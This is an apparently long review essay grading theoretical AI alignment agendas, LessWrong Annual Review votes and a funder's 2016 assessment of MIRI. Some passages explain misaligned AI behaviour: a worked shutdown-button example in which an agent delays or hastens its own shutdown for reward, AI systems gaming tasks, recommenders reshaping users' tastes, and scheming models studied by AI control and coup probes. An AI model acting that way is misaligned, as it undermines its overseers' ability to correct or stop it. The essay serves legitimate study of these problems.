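Here π is a policy, H is the set of distributions, μ is one distribution in the set, and E(U | μ, π) is the expected value of what the agent cares about. Suppose the agent sees a stream of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the others come from a process too complicated to model. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to those other digits and may get them badly wrong. An infra-Bayesian can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is 0 and the rest could be anything", rely on the part it understands, and plan for the worst case on the rest.

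Defining such agents was a start, but Kosoy also needed to show that they can learn. Theorists usually measure this with regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the right hypothesis from the beginning:

regret after T rounds = T × v − total reward

In this formula, v is the best average reward that the agent could have guaranteed. If regret grew as the square root of T, for example, the agent would lose an average of 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million.

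In 2024 Kosoy proved limits of this kind for one family of "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The reviewers credited the work to her agenda as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits". In 2025 she and Alexander Appel extended the approach to a much wider class of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their upper and lower limits are close enough to settle which problems in the class an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, though they don't match exactly. Kosoy and Appel left open whether a computer could do the learning efficiently.

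Another output from 2025, Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, tries to fix a flaw in the theory. Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends the framework to agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world and care about which computations the world is running. In the original version, such an agent could never prefer that a computation not happen, so it couldn't object to a detailed simulation of someone suffering.

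David Matolcsi is the only critic named in all three editions. He studied infra-Bayesianism for several months during a research fellowship and in early 2023 published a review of it that he called "mostly critical". He has since done something similar for ARC Theory's agenda. The 2024 edition names him as a member of ARC Theory, and in 2025 Arb Research lists his *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* among the agenda's outputs. Critics who learn an agenda from the inside are valuable because few outsiders would put months into mathematics this difficult.

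Matolcsi wrote before the regret results of 2024 and 2025, so an objection that the theory lacked such guarantees would now be weaker. A deeper worry is that regret guarantees work best when the agent can recover from its mistakes, as in a bandit problem, where a bad choice wastes only one round. The mistakes that people fear most from advanced AI, such as ending the world, are irreversible. Kosoy calls these mistakes "traps", and an agent can't learn to avoid them by trial and error.

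*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* is Kosoy's own account of what had been done and what remained. It includes proposals for training an aligned AI, the intended end point of her theory of change. In one proposal, the AI works out which agents caused it to exist, decides which of them is its user, and helps that user. Kosoy presented this as a research direction, and it depends on unfinished theory.

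Work on the agenda has solved several problems that Kosoy stated in advance, but the agenda hasn't met its aim. Most of the people building on the results are her collaborators and students. ARIA's funding doesn't prove wider use either because, according to a footnote in the 2024 edition, the support is indirect and the agency pays Kosoy for her work on guaranteed safe AI.

A reader would struggle to reach this grade from the reviews. Leech's labels for the 2023 outputs included "quantum??" and "a logic". By 2025 the titles were more informative, but the list mixed three pieces of new mathematics with an introduction to the subject and LessWrong's category page for infra-Bayesianism. A reader could guess from a title that Kosoy and Appel had proved regret bounds, but would need to open the paper to find out that efficient computation was still missing.

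### Natural abstractions and "The Plan"

John Wentworth gave graders more to assess than most theorists did. In December 2021 he published *The Plan*, a series of questions and answers about his research. He planned to clear up the field's basic confusions about agency, then use that understanding to build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working in time. His median estimate was that AI as generally capable as people would arrive in 10 to 15 years, or roughly 2031 to 2036, though he described this as more of a gut feeling than a careful analysis.

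Nobody can score the first of these forecasts yet, but he did attach odds to success, which OpenAI didn't do for superalignment.

By *The Plan - 2023 Version*, Wentworth had changed the second half of his plan. He now wanted to understand abstraction well enough to interpret an AI's internal concepts reliably, find one that would make a good goal, and "retarget the search". Arb Research explains retargeting as finding the parts of an AI that work like a statement of its goals and replacing them with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has. The new version doesn't require teaching the AI human values from scratch, but it won't work unless the AI has a suitable concept and a goal that people can find and replace.

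Wentworth also wrote that he looks for bottlenecks that many possible plans share and tries to remove them, rather than working towards one fixed plan. This is a sensible way to choose research problems, but it makes the odds from 2021 harder to grade. If his main plan fails but somebody uses the same mathematics to solve alignment in another way, it would be defensible to say either that the plan worked or that it failed.

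The most important mathematical result so far concerns "natural latents", and it addresses whether two minds can translate each other's concepts. Imagine that Alice and Bob each see two long batches of flips, X₁ and X₂, from the same biased coin. They agree on how likely every sequence of flips is, but each may explain the flips with different hidden variables. The coin's bias, Λ, has two special properties:

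- Mediation: once you know the bias, one batch tells you nothing more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out the bias almost exactly from either batch alone.

A natural latent is a variable that is redundant across two batches, X₁ and X₂, and also mediates between them. Suppose Alice's concept A is redundant, so either batch alone reveals it, and Bob's concept B mediates, so the batches are independent once B is known. Given B, the value of A read from X₁ must then be independent of the value read from X₂. But these values are always the same, and independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. Knowing B therefore fixes A, so Bob can translate Alice's concept into his own.

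In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell proved that the result holds under small violations of the two properties, which matters because real concepts will never satisfy them exactly. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee translation. This answers a precise version of a question Wentworth had been asking for years.

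But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that two agents with nearly identical predictions would have nearly equivalent natural latents. In 2024, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gave a counterexample, which the 2024 edition includes in its list of outputs. This is a serious gap, because two real minds never agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell deserve credit for publishing it so plainly.

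The theorem also can't establish that real minds use natural latents. Some of the best evidence on that question comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as vision and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar to each other. This finding fits Wentworth's hypothesis, but it doesn't show that different minds would converge on the concepts people most need an AI to share, such as what its user would want.

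Wentworth has tried to test the theory in practice. In his 2024 update, he said that he and Lorell had spent a few months working on an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network. A working editor would have been good evidence that the theory identifies real features of a network, but they didn't produce one. The three outputs that the 2024 reviewers listed for the agenda are all theoretical.

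Other theorists have taken up related questions. Arb Research lists ten outputs for natural abstractions in 2025 and credits only one of them to Wentworth by name. The others include Sam Eisenstat's separate theory of concepts, "condensation", and the paper on factored space models by Garrabrant and colleagues. The edition ends with a passage by Demski, who had felt for a decade that AI safety researchers slowly drift apart. In spring 2025 his conversations with Garrabrant and others began to change his research, and it seemed to him that "we had arrived at a shared space". This is one researcher's impression of a small circle of friends, but it describes an effect on his work, which is closer to use than a citation is.

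The natural latents theorem counts as "solved", and there are early signs that theorists are using it. *The Plan* as a whole is "not met and not yet due". A reader can learn part of this from the reviews, because the titles include the main result and its most important weakness. But the reader wouldn't learn that Wentworth had given odds, that he had said when he expected advanced AI, or that he had changed the plan's second half.

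### Causal foundations

The original aim of the causal foundations agenda was to design environments that give an AI no incentive to defect. In the researchers' diagrams, arrows connect an AI's choices, their effects on the world, and its reward.

An AI that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click can get clicks directly, by showing people posts they like, or indirectly, by changing what they like. For example, people who are shown a lot of outrage may become more likely to click on it. The indirect route gives the AI an incentive to change its users. One remedy is a "path-specific objective", which rewards the AI only for effects along the direct route. A developer could, for instance, base the reward on how the user would have responded before the AI influenced them. In Leech's account, this approach is attractive because nobody has to write down a full theory of human values.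 Designers still have to make sure that the AI doesn't accidentally do serious damage to the parts of the world they leave out of the objective.

This analysis is only useful if capable AI systems respond to the causal structure of their surroundings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that keeps its regret low across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model becomes more accurate as the agent approaches perfect performance.

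For example, a barometer's needle falls before rain, so a shopkeeper who watches it can decide whether to put out umbrellas. If a child pushes the needle down on a sunny day, a shopkeeper who has learned only that a low needle goes with rain will put out umbrellas anyway. A shopkeeper who still decides correctly when told what the child did must in effect know that air pressure moves the needle and that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

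In their proof, Richens and Everitt imagine gradually changing the environment and recording the point where the agent switches from one decision to another. Each switching point gives some information about the probabilities the agent is acting on. With enough of these points, an observer can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

The theorem supports the agenda's starting point, because it gives a reason to expect capable agents to contain the kind of model that the diagrams describe. But Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision doesn't influence the other variables that determine its reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the most important case in the example of recommended posts, where an AI changes its users' tastes to get more clicks.

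In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues partly filled this gap with *General agents contain world models*, which considers agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. They proved that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and that an observer can again recover these predictions from its behaviour. But the theorem makes a different simplification, because it assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. This assumption fails for a recommender system, which can't see its users' minds.

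Neither theorem shows how to build an environment without bad incentives. They also make it less plausible that a designer could keep an AI safe simply by making sure it never learns how its actions affect people, because an AI that is both general and robust would probably have to learn this.

Some of the group's concepts have been used in experiments. In 2025 Everitt and colleagues tested how far language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. Arb Research listed this study under evaluations of AI capabilities, so a reader who looked only under the agenda's own heading would miss it. The study is a modest example of the concepts being used, because its measure differs from the one in the group's 2024 paper on goal-directedness and one of the same researchers led it.

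A fair assessment is that the researchers solved an important question about agents, but the aim recorded in 2023 hasn't been met. The 2024 edition mostly conveys the result, because the title *Robust agents learn causal world models* is almost a statement of the theorem. It is much less helpful for judging whether the aim was met, since the theory of change is just "as above".

A member of the group commented that Leech had left several outputs out of the 2023 edition that seemed as important as the ones he listed, and he promised to add them. One was Ryan Carey and Everitt's paper on human control of AI. The commenter's summary was that corrigibility "is not exactly the right thing to be aiming for" if you want an AI to behave well when people shut it down. Anyone who claims to have solved corrigibility therefore has to say which version of the problem they mean.

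### Holtman's disputed solution

Koen Holtman made a claim of this kind in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). In the 2023 edition, Leech pointed readers to it as "Holtman's neglected result", which suggests that people had overlooked an existing solution. One commenter thought it sounded exciting and asked for a summary of the 35-page paper. Another spent an hour or two reconstructing the argument and concluded that it doesn't solve corrigibility.

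The problem goes back to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and keeps the shutdown mechanism working. It is easy to get some of these properties but hard to get all of them together.

Holtman tested his design in a small simulated world. A number represents the time left until a person presses the button. It starts at 6, and at each step the agent chooses one of four actions. These are the values the commenter gave:

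| Action | Reward before the press | Change in time left |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | −1 |
| Delay the press | 8 | −0.4 |
| Hasten the press | 8 | −1.6 |
| Stay shut down | 0 | −1 |

After the press, staying shut down still gives 0 and everything else gives less, so the agent shuts down. Each reward is worth 10% less for every step the agent waits for it.

Without any correction, the agent interferes with the button. If it only works, it collects six rewards before the press, worth about 47 in total after discounting. Its best policy is to work once, delay 12 times and work once more, which gives 14 rewards worth about 64 in total.

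Holtman's remedy is "utility indifference". When someone presses the button, the agent receives an extra reward that makes up for everything it would have received if nobody had ever pressed it. In this world the extra reward is 100, because a reward of 10 at every step forever is worth 100 at this discount rate. An agent that works until the press now gets a total of 100 whether the press comes early or late. Either delaying or hastening the press loses the agent 2 and gains it nothing.

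The commenter recognised this as essentially the solution Soares and colleagues had already considered, and expected it to have the same weakness. If the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, it has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working.

Holtman's paper also describes a modified agent that gets a larger reward for being shut down after the button is pressed, which gives it a reason to protect the shutdown mechanism. The commenter's main objection is that Holtman didn't reduce the compensation to match. If so, the agent now benefits from a press, and it will give up some reward to make the press happen sooner if it can bring it forward far enough.

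To see how this could happen, suppose that being shut down is worth an extra 10 (a made-up figure) at the moment of the press. An agent that just works gets about 105. If the hastening action can bring about the press immediately, an agent that uses it gets 107, so it presses its own button. If the designer cuts the compensation from 100 to 90, working is worth 100 again and hastening is worth 98, so the incentive disappears. The dispute therefore depends on whether the compensation in Holtman's design accounts for the larger reward.

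Holtman replied that he agreed with some of the summary but that his modified agent has no incentive to press the button. If it did, he argued, the agent in his simulation would have pressed it, and he couldn't have proved the theorem in his paper. The simulation is weak evidence, because the commenter was worried about hastening by a large amount and the paper's default setting is only 0.6. In the example above, hastening by 0.6 isn't worth its cost, so an agent with the faulty incentive would still look well behaved. The proof is a better defence if it covers large values too. The objection isn't decisive either, since the commenter based this part of the verdict on a quick skim.

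Holtman also said that the commenter had misunderstood the purpose of the modification. He wanted the agent to preserve the equipment it needs to carry out a shutdown. He treats this as a separate requirement that Soares and colleagues hadn't listed. To protect the button itself, he proposed building it so that the agent would have to spend substantial resources to press or disable it. This is reasonable engineering for an agent of limited power, but less reassuring for one that can easily get more resources.

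He wrote that whether corrigibility is solved depends on what kind of corrigibility and what sense of "solved" people have in mind, and that he might agree that certain kinds remain open. He partly blamed the paper's dense mathematics for its neglect and pointed to two later papers that present the same results more accessibly.

The most accurate grade is "published, solution disputed". Someone could settle the narrow question by running the modified agent with a much stronger hastening action and seeing whether it presses the button. If it doesn't, Holtman has answered the commenter's most serious objection. People could still argue about whether his version of corrigibility is the one they need.

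Someone who read only the 2023 entry would probably have given Holtman too much credit, since Leech's phrase is the only description there. The comments are far more useful, but they end without agreement, and the corrigibility entries in the next two editions don't mention Holtman. The 2025 corrigibility entries do include a much clearer verdict on a different proposal. Arb Research lists *Serious Flaws in CAST*, a post by Max Harms about the corrigibility proposal that the reviewers had credited to him as an output the year before.

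## What readers concluded a year or more later

Koen Holtman's claim was checked carefully only because one reader asked about it and another had an hour or two to spare. LessWrong's Annual Review makes such checks routine by having users vote on and review posts one to two years after publication.

A high rank doesn't prove that the research behind a post succeeded, because voters may think that the post was worth reading, that its claims were true, or that the agenda it describes delivered what its author promised. For posts from 2020, organisers asked users to vote for those that had made "a significant intellectual contribution", according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*. In *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, a vote of +1 stands for "good", +4 for "important" and +9 for "extremely important", so voters could give a high score to a post they considered important but wrong.

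Reviewers often judge a post's importance separately from whether it is true. One LessWrong reviewer of a post on using gene editing to make adults more intelligent, which came third among the posts from 2023, was "convinced of its importance" but sceptical of some of its core claims. Another reviewer there gave a post +4 because its subject seemed important, and would have given it +9 "if it was better argued". One user voted as strongly as possible against a post on vegan advocacy because they thought it misrepresented the people it quoted. The ranking combines these votes, so readers can't tell from it what each voter was judging.

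Reviewers rarely address whether an agenda has delivered. For example, one reviewer called developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, one of the most interesting alignment agendas, and liked that it uses "a powerful mathematical tool that seems potentially suitable for the purpose". This praise is for the agenda's promise, and the agenda could still fail.

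### How theory posts ranked

Most theoretical agendas with a following on LessWrong have had at least one post in a final vote. The ranks come from *2018 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

| Subject | Post | Year of post | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | *Embedded Agents* | 2018 | 1st of 75 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | ARC's first technical report | 2021 | 4th of 149 |
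| Infra-Bayesianism | *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* | 2021 | 51st of 149 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* | 2023 | 47th of about 210 |
| Natural abstractions | *The Plan* | 2021 | 22nd of 149 |
| Natural abstractions | *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro* | 2021 | 90th of 149 |
| Natural abstractions | *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* | 2021 | 120th of 149 |
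| Natural abstractions | *Natural Latents: The Math* | 2023 | 17th of about 210 |
| Shard theory | *The shard theory of human values* | 2022 | 49th of 168 |
| Shard theory | *Contra shard theory* | 2022 | 117th of 168 |
| Sharp left turn | *A central AI alignment problem* | 2022 | 43rd of 168 |
| Sharp left turn | *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* | 2022 | 157th of 168 |

Posts that set out a big idea tend to rank higher than posts that report on the work. John Wentworth's general plan ranked 98 places above his project update from the same year. The pattern has exceptions. His mathematical post on natural latents ranked much higher than *The Plan - 2023 Version*, which came 61st.

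Small differences in rank mean little. In the 2018 Review, the median post got votes from only 17 people, and the organisers estimated that changing a post's score by 10 to 15 points could move it about 10 places. They thought the very top of the list was more reliable, so *Embedded Agents* probably deserved to be at or near first place. Participation has since grown, from 59 voters in the first Review to 333 in the Review of posts from 2022.

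*Embedded Agents*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains in words and drawings why an agent that is part of the world is hard to describe mathematically. The post has only two written reviews on LessWrong. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, apparently discussing this post, called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's research agenda then available. This praise is for the explanation and would be true even if MIRI never solved any of the problems in the post.

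The votes on shard theory show a similar gap. The highest-ranked post from shard theorists, *Reward is not the optimization target*, came fifth in its year. Its main point is that an AI trained with rewards won't necessarily want reward. Readers can find this useful without accepting any particular account of how values form, so its high rank isn't evidence that shard theorists were getting closer to their quantitative rules.

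Praise for an idea can also outlast the research on it. Nate Soares's original post on the sharp left turn has one written review on LessWrong. Users voted the post into 43rd place in a Review that began in December 2023, two months after members of a small group studying the idea published their post-mortem. A year later, a reviewer of another post still counted the sharp left turn among "the most important high-level takes". These readers may be right, because Soares could have described a real danger even though the group failed to work out how it would happen. But the post's rank would mislead anyone who used it to judge the group's project.

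Ranks are also a poor guide to who won an argument. *Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques* came 14th among the posts from 2023, three places above Wentworth's own post on natural latents. *Contra shard theory* came 68 places below the post introducing the theory. Voters may have thought the first critique was stronger, but it was also a long survey of the whole agenda, while the second dealt with a particular thought experiment.

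### How the shallow review fared

Leech's 2023 shallow review came 46th, which put it among the 50 posts that LessWrong displays as the best of that year. Kosoy's report on her agenda came 47th. The year before, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's summary of the field came 56th, narrowly missing the equivalent group. Larks's literature review for 2018 was among the top 10 of the 20 AI posts in the first Review.

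The result supports Leech's view that people wanted an index of the field. It doesn't show that the index is accurate, since few voters could have checked more than a handful of entries. The researchers who wrote in to correct their own entries did far more to test that.

Lists of current work also become less useful quickly. When the organisers compiled the early Reviews into books, they skipped some posts that didn't suit the format. One organiser gave the example of Larks's annual surveys, which he considered extremely long and not very relevant to readers three years later. But old surveys are what someone needs to find out what researchers were promising at the time, so a vote on lasting value to general readers will tend to underrate them.

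*Loudly Give Up, Don't Quietly Fade* ranked six places above the shallow review. LessWrong's users evidently like the idea of announcing that a project is over, though alignment researchers don't often do it.

### What reviewers added to the votes

In the 2018 Review, Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, separated the parts of Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that held up from those that didn't. A theorem shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and many people took this as a reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals. Shah replied that the theorem rules out very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to whatever the agent happens to do.

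Filan thought that Shah had proved his main point but that his title was arguably less true. Other coherence arguments show, for example, that a sensible agent won't agree to hand over unlimited money for nothing, which suggests some goal-directedness. The post came 12th, but Filan's few sentences are more useful than the rank to anyone who wants to rely on the argument.

The dispute over Richard Ngo's *Realism about Rationality* mattered even more for agent foundations. Ngo argued that people shouldn't expect a clean mathematical theory of rationality and intelligence. If he is right, much of agent foundations is a search for a theory that doesn't exist. Kosoy disagreed at length, starting from the question of why some sciences are clean and others messy.

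Filan first thought it was important for something like Ngo's post to exist, but later considered the post "not fit for purpose". He, Shah and Demski had argued about it at length before discovering that they partly meant different things by "realism". Shah took the opposing view to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as real as a theory of liberalism, while Demski had another comparison in mind. Another reviewer thought the supposed disagreement was a straw man.

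One voter used 465 of their 500 points to cast a vote of −30 on the post. The organisers estimated that this could have lowered its rank by 20 to 30 places in a field of 75. A low rank therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the community had rejected Ngo's scepticism about theory. The written reviews suggest that the participants hadn't agreed on what they were disagreeing about. Kosoy's later theorems don't settle the disagreement either, because clean results about idealised agents are compatible with real intelligence being messy.

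Reviewers sometimes criticised an agenda directly. One had been sceptical of David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture from the start and, in a review of a 2023 explanation of it, remained sceptical, "especially about the technical work that has been done thus far". The reviewer added that Dalrymple often had more specific proposals in conversation than the post contained, but that these hadn't changed their mind much. The post came 24th. The reviewer's doubts have held up reasonably well, because the programme's aims later narrowed, but no result shows that the original plan was impossible.

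Wentworth made a broader criticism of AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their developers. He wrote that such scheming by early advanced AI accounts for only a small part of the risk. He saw a larger problem in people asking those systems to work out how to align superintelligence and being unable to tell whether the answers are right.

Chen and colleagues' results with automated researchers don't refute him, because they chose problems where success is easy to check. But the control paper he was criticising came first in the vote among all posts from 2023, so someone who read only the rankings would also miss his objection.

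### Authors reviewing their own posts

Authors know best what they expected when they wrote a post, so their reviews of their own posts are the closest the Annual Review comes to checking a promise. But they also have reasons to judge their own work kindly. Filan said he reviewed one post after its author had already done so because "authors may well have distorted views of their own works".

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie admitted most clearly that an expectation had failed. His post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that interpretability research was unlikely to make AI much safer. Reviewing it about a year later, he was still happy to have written it but said that some of its claims were "now incorrect". He had become more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break another network's internal activity into many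 simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time.

A few months after Segerie's correction, Google DeepMind published the negative results that led it to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. His update may still have been right overall, since he had written that big problems remained with the method and had other reasons for optimism. But he made it in a particularly hopeful year for the method, and a review written in the summer of 2025 would probably have been gloomier.

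Alex Turner wrote in a review of his own 2018 post on impact measures that it hadn't communicated the key insights well, and that he had spent much of the following year thinking about his "pedagogical mistakes". He was writing a new series, *Reframing Impact*, to explain the insights better. He was still confident in the ideas, but his review doesn't settle whether penalising side effects would make an advanced AI safe.

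Some authors found that they had been too pessimistic. Victoria Krakovna maintains a list of cases in which AI systems cheated at their tasks, for example by exploiting a bug in a game to get points. It had 30 examples when she posted it in April 2018, and people had sent in 20 more by the time she reviewed it. She wrote that it had caught on "definitely more than I expected". Anyone could check this, because the new examples and researchers' use of the list are public.

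In his review of his own post, Shah still considered his argument about coherence sound, but didn't think the community believed it yet. His pessimism proved accurate, as people were still having much the same argument after five years. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by another author, appeared in 2021, and *There are no coherence theorems* followed in 2023. A reviewer of the 2023 post had heard many such arguments and thought they were "never especially useful". Voters had lost interest by then, and the two later posts ranked 123rd and 200th.

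In a review of *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan still endorsed the post and described something close to a research goal. Filan thought the post's main contribution was to ask for a definition of optimisation that handles cases like the bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle but would be strange to call an optimiser. Ideally, the definition would refer to a system's mechanism, so that people could identify an optimiser by inspecting it.

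Filan had picked a fruitful question. In June 2020 Alex Flint proposed that an optimising system is one that tends towards a small set of states from many starting points, even when disturbed. His post ranked 10th or 11th for its year, depending on whose votes are counted. But Flint's definition depends on how a system behaves over time, while Filan wanted one based on the system's mechanism. The 2024 shallow review still described the "Understanding optimisation" agenda as seeking a formal definition, so the goal remained open more than four years after Filan's review.

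The most successful authors describe how others have used their work. One author of the 2023 control paper wrote that he was "very proud of it" and listed what had followed, including research by AI companies. Such a list is easy to verify and is good evidence that people used the work, but it can't refute Wentworth's objection, because a whole field can build on a paper that addresses a minor risk.

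Reviews by colleagues fall somewhere in between. Someone from Redwood Research declared a conflict of interest before praising a Redwood post on "coup probes", which check a model's internals for signs that it is attempting a takeover. The reviewer referred to the post "constantly" but regretted that researchers hadn't followed it up with more experimental work. That criticism is believable because it goes against Redwood's interest, and it describes another idea that spread faster than the evidence for it.

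An author's review of their own post can be useful even if the post ranks low. Krakovna's review of *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* won a prize for reviewers, although the post ranked 157th.

### Who votes and which research they see

Many of the people who judge the posts also write them. Users with at least 1,000 karma (points from other users' votes on their writing) made up 36% of voters on posts from 2022 but cast 56% of the votes. Organisers have also often given such users extra weight. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, they counted three times as much as everyone else, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* describes weighting votes by each user's normal voting power on the site.

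The result can depend on who votes. Voters as a whole chose a COVID risk calculator as the best post of 2020, while high-karma users and Alignment Forum members chose a report on when advanced AI might arrive. In the 2018 vote, Alignment Forum users also moved *Are minimal circuits daemon-free?* into the overall top 10. That post is about whether the smallest program that solves a problem could contain a hidden optimiser with goals of its own. Specialists in theory would value this sort of question more than other readers would.

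Authors can't vote for their own posts, but they can vote against competing ones. One author admitted after the first Review that he had lowered all his votes by two points, partly for this reason, and thought a purely selfish voter would have gone further. He doubted anyone else had done the same. A less deliberate bias seems more likely, since researchers naturally think the problems they work on are important.

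Kosoy was among the most upvoted reviewers of the posts from 2018. For 2024, the organisers wrote that she was "holding down the fort" among 94 reviewers, and praised her for choosing different subjects from everyone else. She also leads one of the agendas that the Review is meant to help people judge. Her expertise makes her reviews of other theorists valuable, but few people are equally qualified to review her work. On LessWrong, the introduction to infra-Bayesianism that she wrote with Diffractor has only two written reviews, and the first post on Wentworth's natural abstraction project has only one.

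An agenda without popular posts may not get even that much attention. Of the 4,826 posts from 2024, users nominated 671, and only 196 got both a review and a positive nomination vote total. In the comments on *The 2020 Review*, a researcher predicted that his two good posts of the year, on preferences and on hierarchical planning, would probably be left out because they had received little discussion. The ranking for 2023 includes nothing from Vincent Conitzer's FOCAL or Tom Everitt's causal foundations group, which publish many of their results as academic papers. Voters never considered that work, so its absence doesn't mean they rated it poorly.

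Even prominent researchers' work can be overlooked. In 2019 Garrabrant co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, which argues that building AI that understands people very well may carry serious risks. A colleague considered it one of the most valuable alignment posts to date but wrote no review. He explained in the comments on *2019 Review* that he had little time and thought his opinion shouldn't count for much because he wasn't an alignment researcher. He had also felt it would be uncouth to praise a post without detailed reasons. He later decided a short remark might have been enough to start a discussion.

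The post did poorly, and Garrabrant was sad but not surprised, because he had been promoting the idea for years without success. Nearly every concrete plan for safe AI relied on detailed models of humans, and he thought the main problem was that he had no good answer when people asked what they should do instead.

### Whether the delay helps

Supporters of the Annual Review can point out that its votes don't just repeat a post's first reception. In the first Review, the correlation between a post's karma and its vote total was 0.355, or 0.425 without one unusual post. Even at the higher figure, karma accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the votes. After the second Review, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the weak correlation an important check on whether the effort was worthwhile.

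The difference between karma and the later verdicts is weaker support than it seems, because a random ranking would have no correlation with karma at all. With so few votes per post, some of the difference must be noise. It would be more convincing to show that the later verdicts predict which ideas researchers still use in five or ten years, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

The written arguments are better evidence. Filan and his colleagues found that they had misunderstood each other about realism. The discussion of *Thoughts on Human Models* went further, although it took place after the vote. When a critic pressed Garrabrant on the risks described in the post, he realised that the post had "probably failed to communicate my true reason". He explained that it is very hard to separate an AI's safe reasoning about people from its dangerous reasoning about them. If developers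 restricted the AI to designing better transistors, they might be able to notice when it started thinking about people at all. The critic wasn't fully persuaded, but readers now had a much clearer argument to assess.

A year or two isn't long for theoretical research. One reviewer of the 2022 posts on LessWrong gave "decent probability" to one series being the year's most important contribution, but was "really not confident of that". Sometimes the evidence does arrive in time. Wentworth and David Lorell published a serious limitation of natural latents in 2024, before users voted on the 2023 post about them. The post still came 17th, so voters either thought the mathematics was valuable anyway or hadn't heard about the limitation.

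Users ranked *Embedded Agents* first in January 2020, before most of the evidence about the research was available. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team about four years later. Each post goes through the Annual Review only once, so voters who have changed their minds about the research since 2020 have not been able to vote again.

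## What funders expected and what they later reported

Funders' records should be among the best places to compare what people expected of a project with what it produced. A funder has to judge the same researchers again each time they apply for more money, whereas LessWrong's users vote on a post only once. Funders also see applications, budgets, references and sometimes unpublished results.

Most of what funders publish doesn't compare what they expected from a project with what it achieved. When they explain why they made a grant, they state only what they expect. When they renew a grant, they may comment on the work so far, but they are mainly deciding what to do next, and that decision also depends on their budget and the applicant's other options. They check whether a project met the original expectation only when they evaluate its results.

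Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has published at least one evaluation of AI safety work it funded. In 2015 it contributed $1,186,000 to an AI safety research competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and it reported on the results after the projects had been running for a year and a half. For theoretical alignment work, funders' reasons for making grants and records of renewals are much easier to find than evaluations.

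### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It also published a long explanation, because it and others had found MIRI's research hard to assess.

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all from its agent foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because this would help Open Philanthropy judge what another new researcher would contribute. Four technical advisors, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, reviewed the written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand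 how the agenda could make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare views.

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers how good the research was and how much it would matter if it succeeded. On quality, reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper on proof-checking software that can reason about systems like itself, and an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

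The advisors generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's language models. In 2024, MIRI concluded that alignment research wouldn't succeed in time, which gives this doubt some support, although MIRI was pessimistic about other people's research too.

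MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about how much progress it made. But a funder can't simply accept this argument, because an organization could defend poor work the same way. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and said they mostly matched the predictions it had made in advance with low confidence.

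*MIRI update and fundraising case* traces some of the disagreement to MIRI's pessimism about aligning advanced AI without methods that have a firmer theoretical basis than current machine learning. This part of the disagreement had little to do with the quality of the papers, since someone who expects ordinary methods to be good enough could find no mistakes in the proofs and still see little reason to pay for more.

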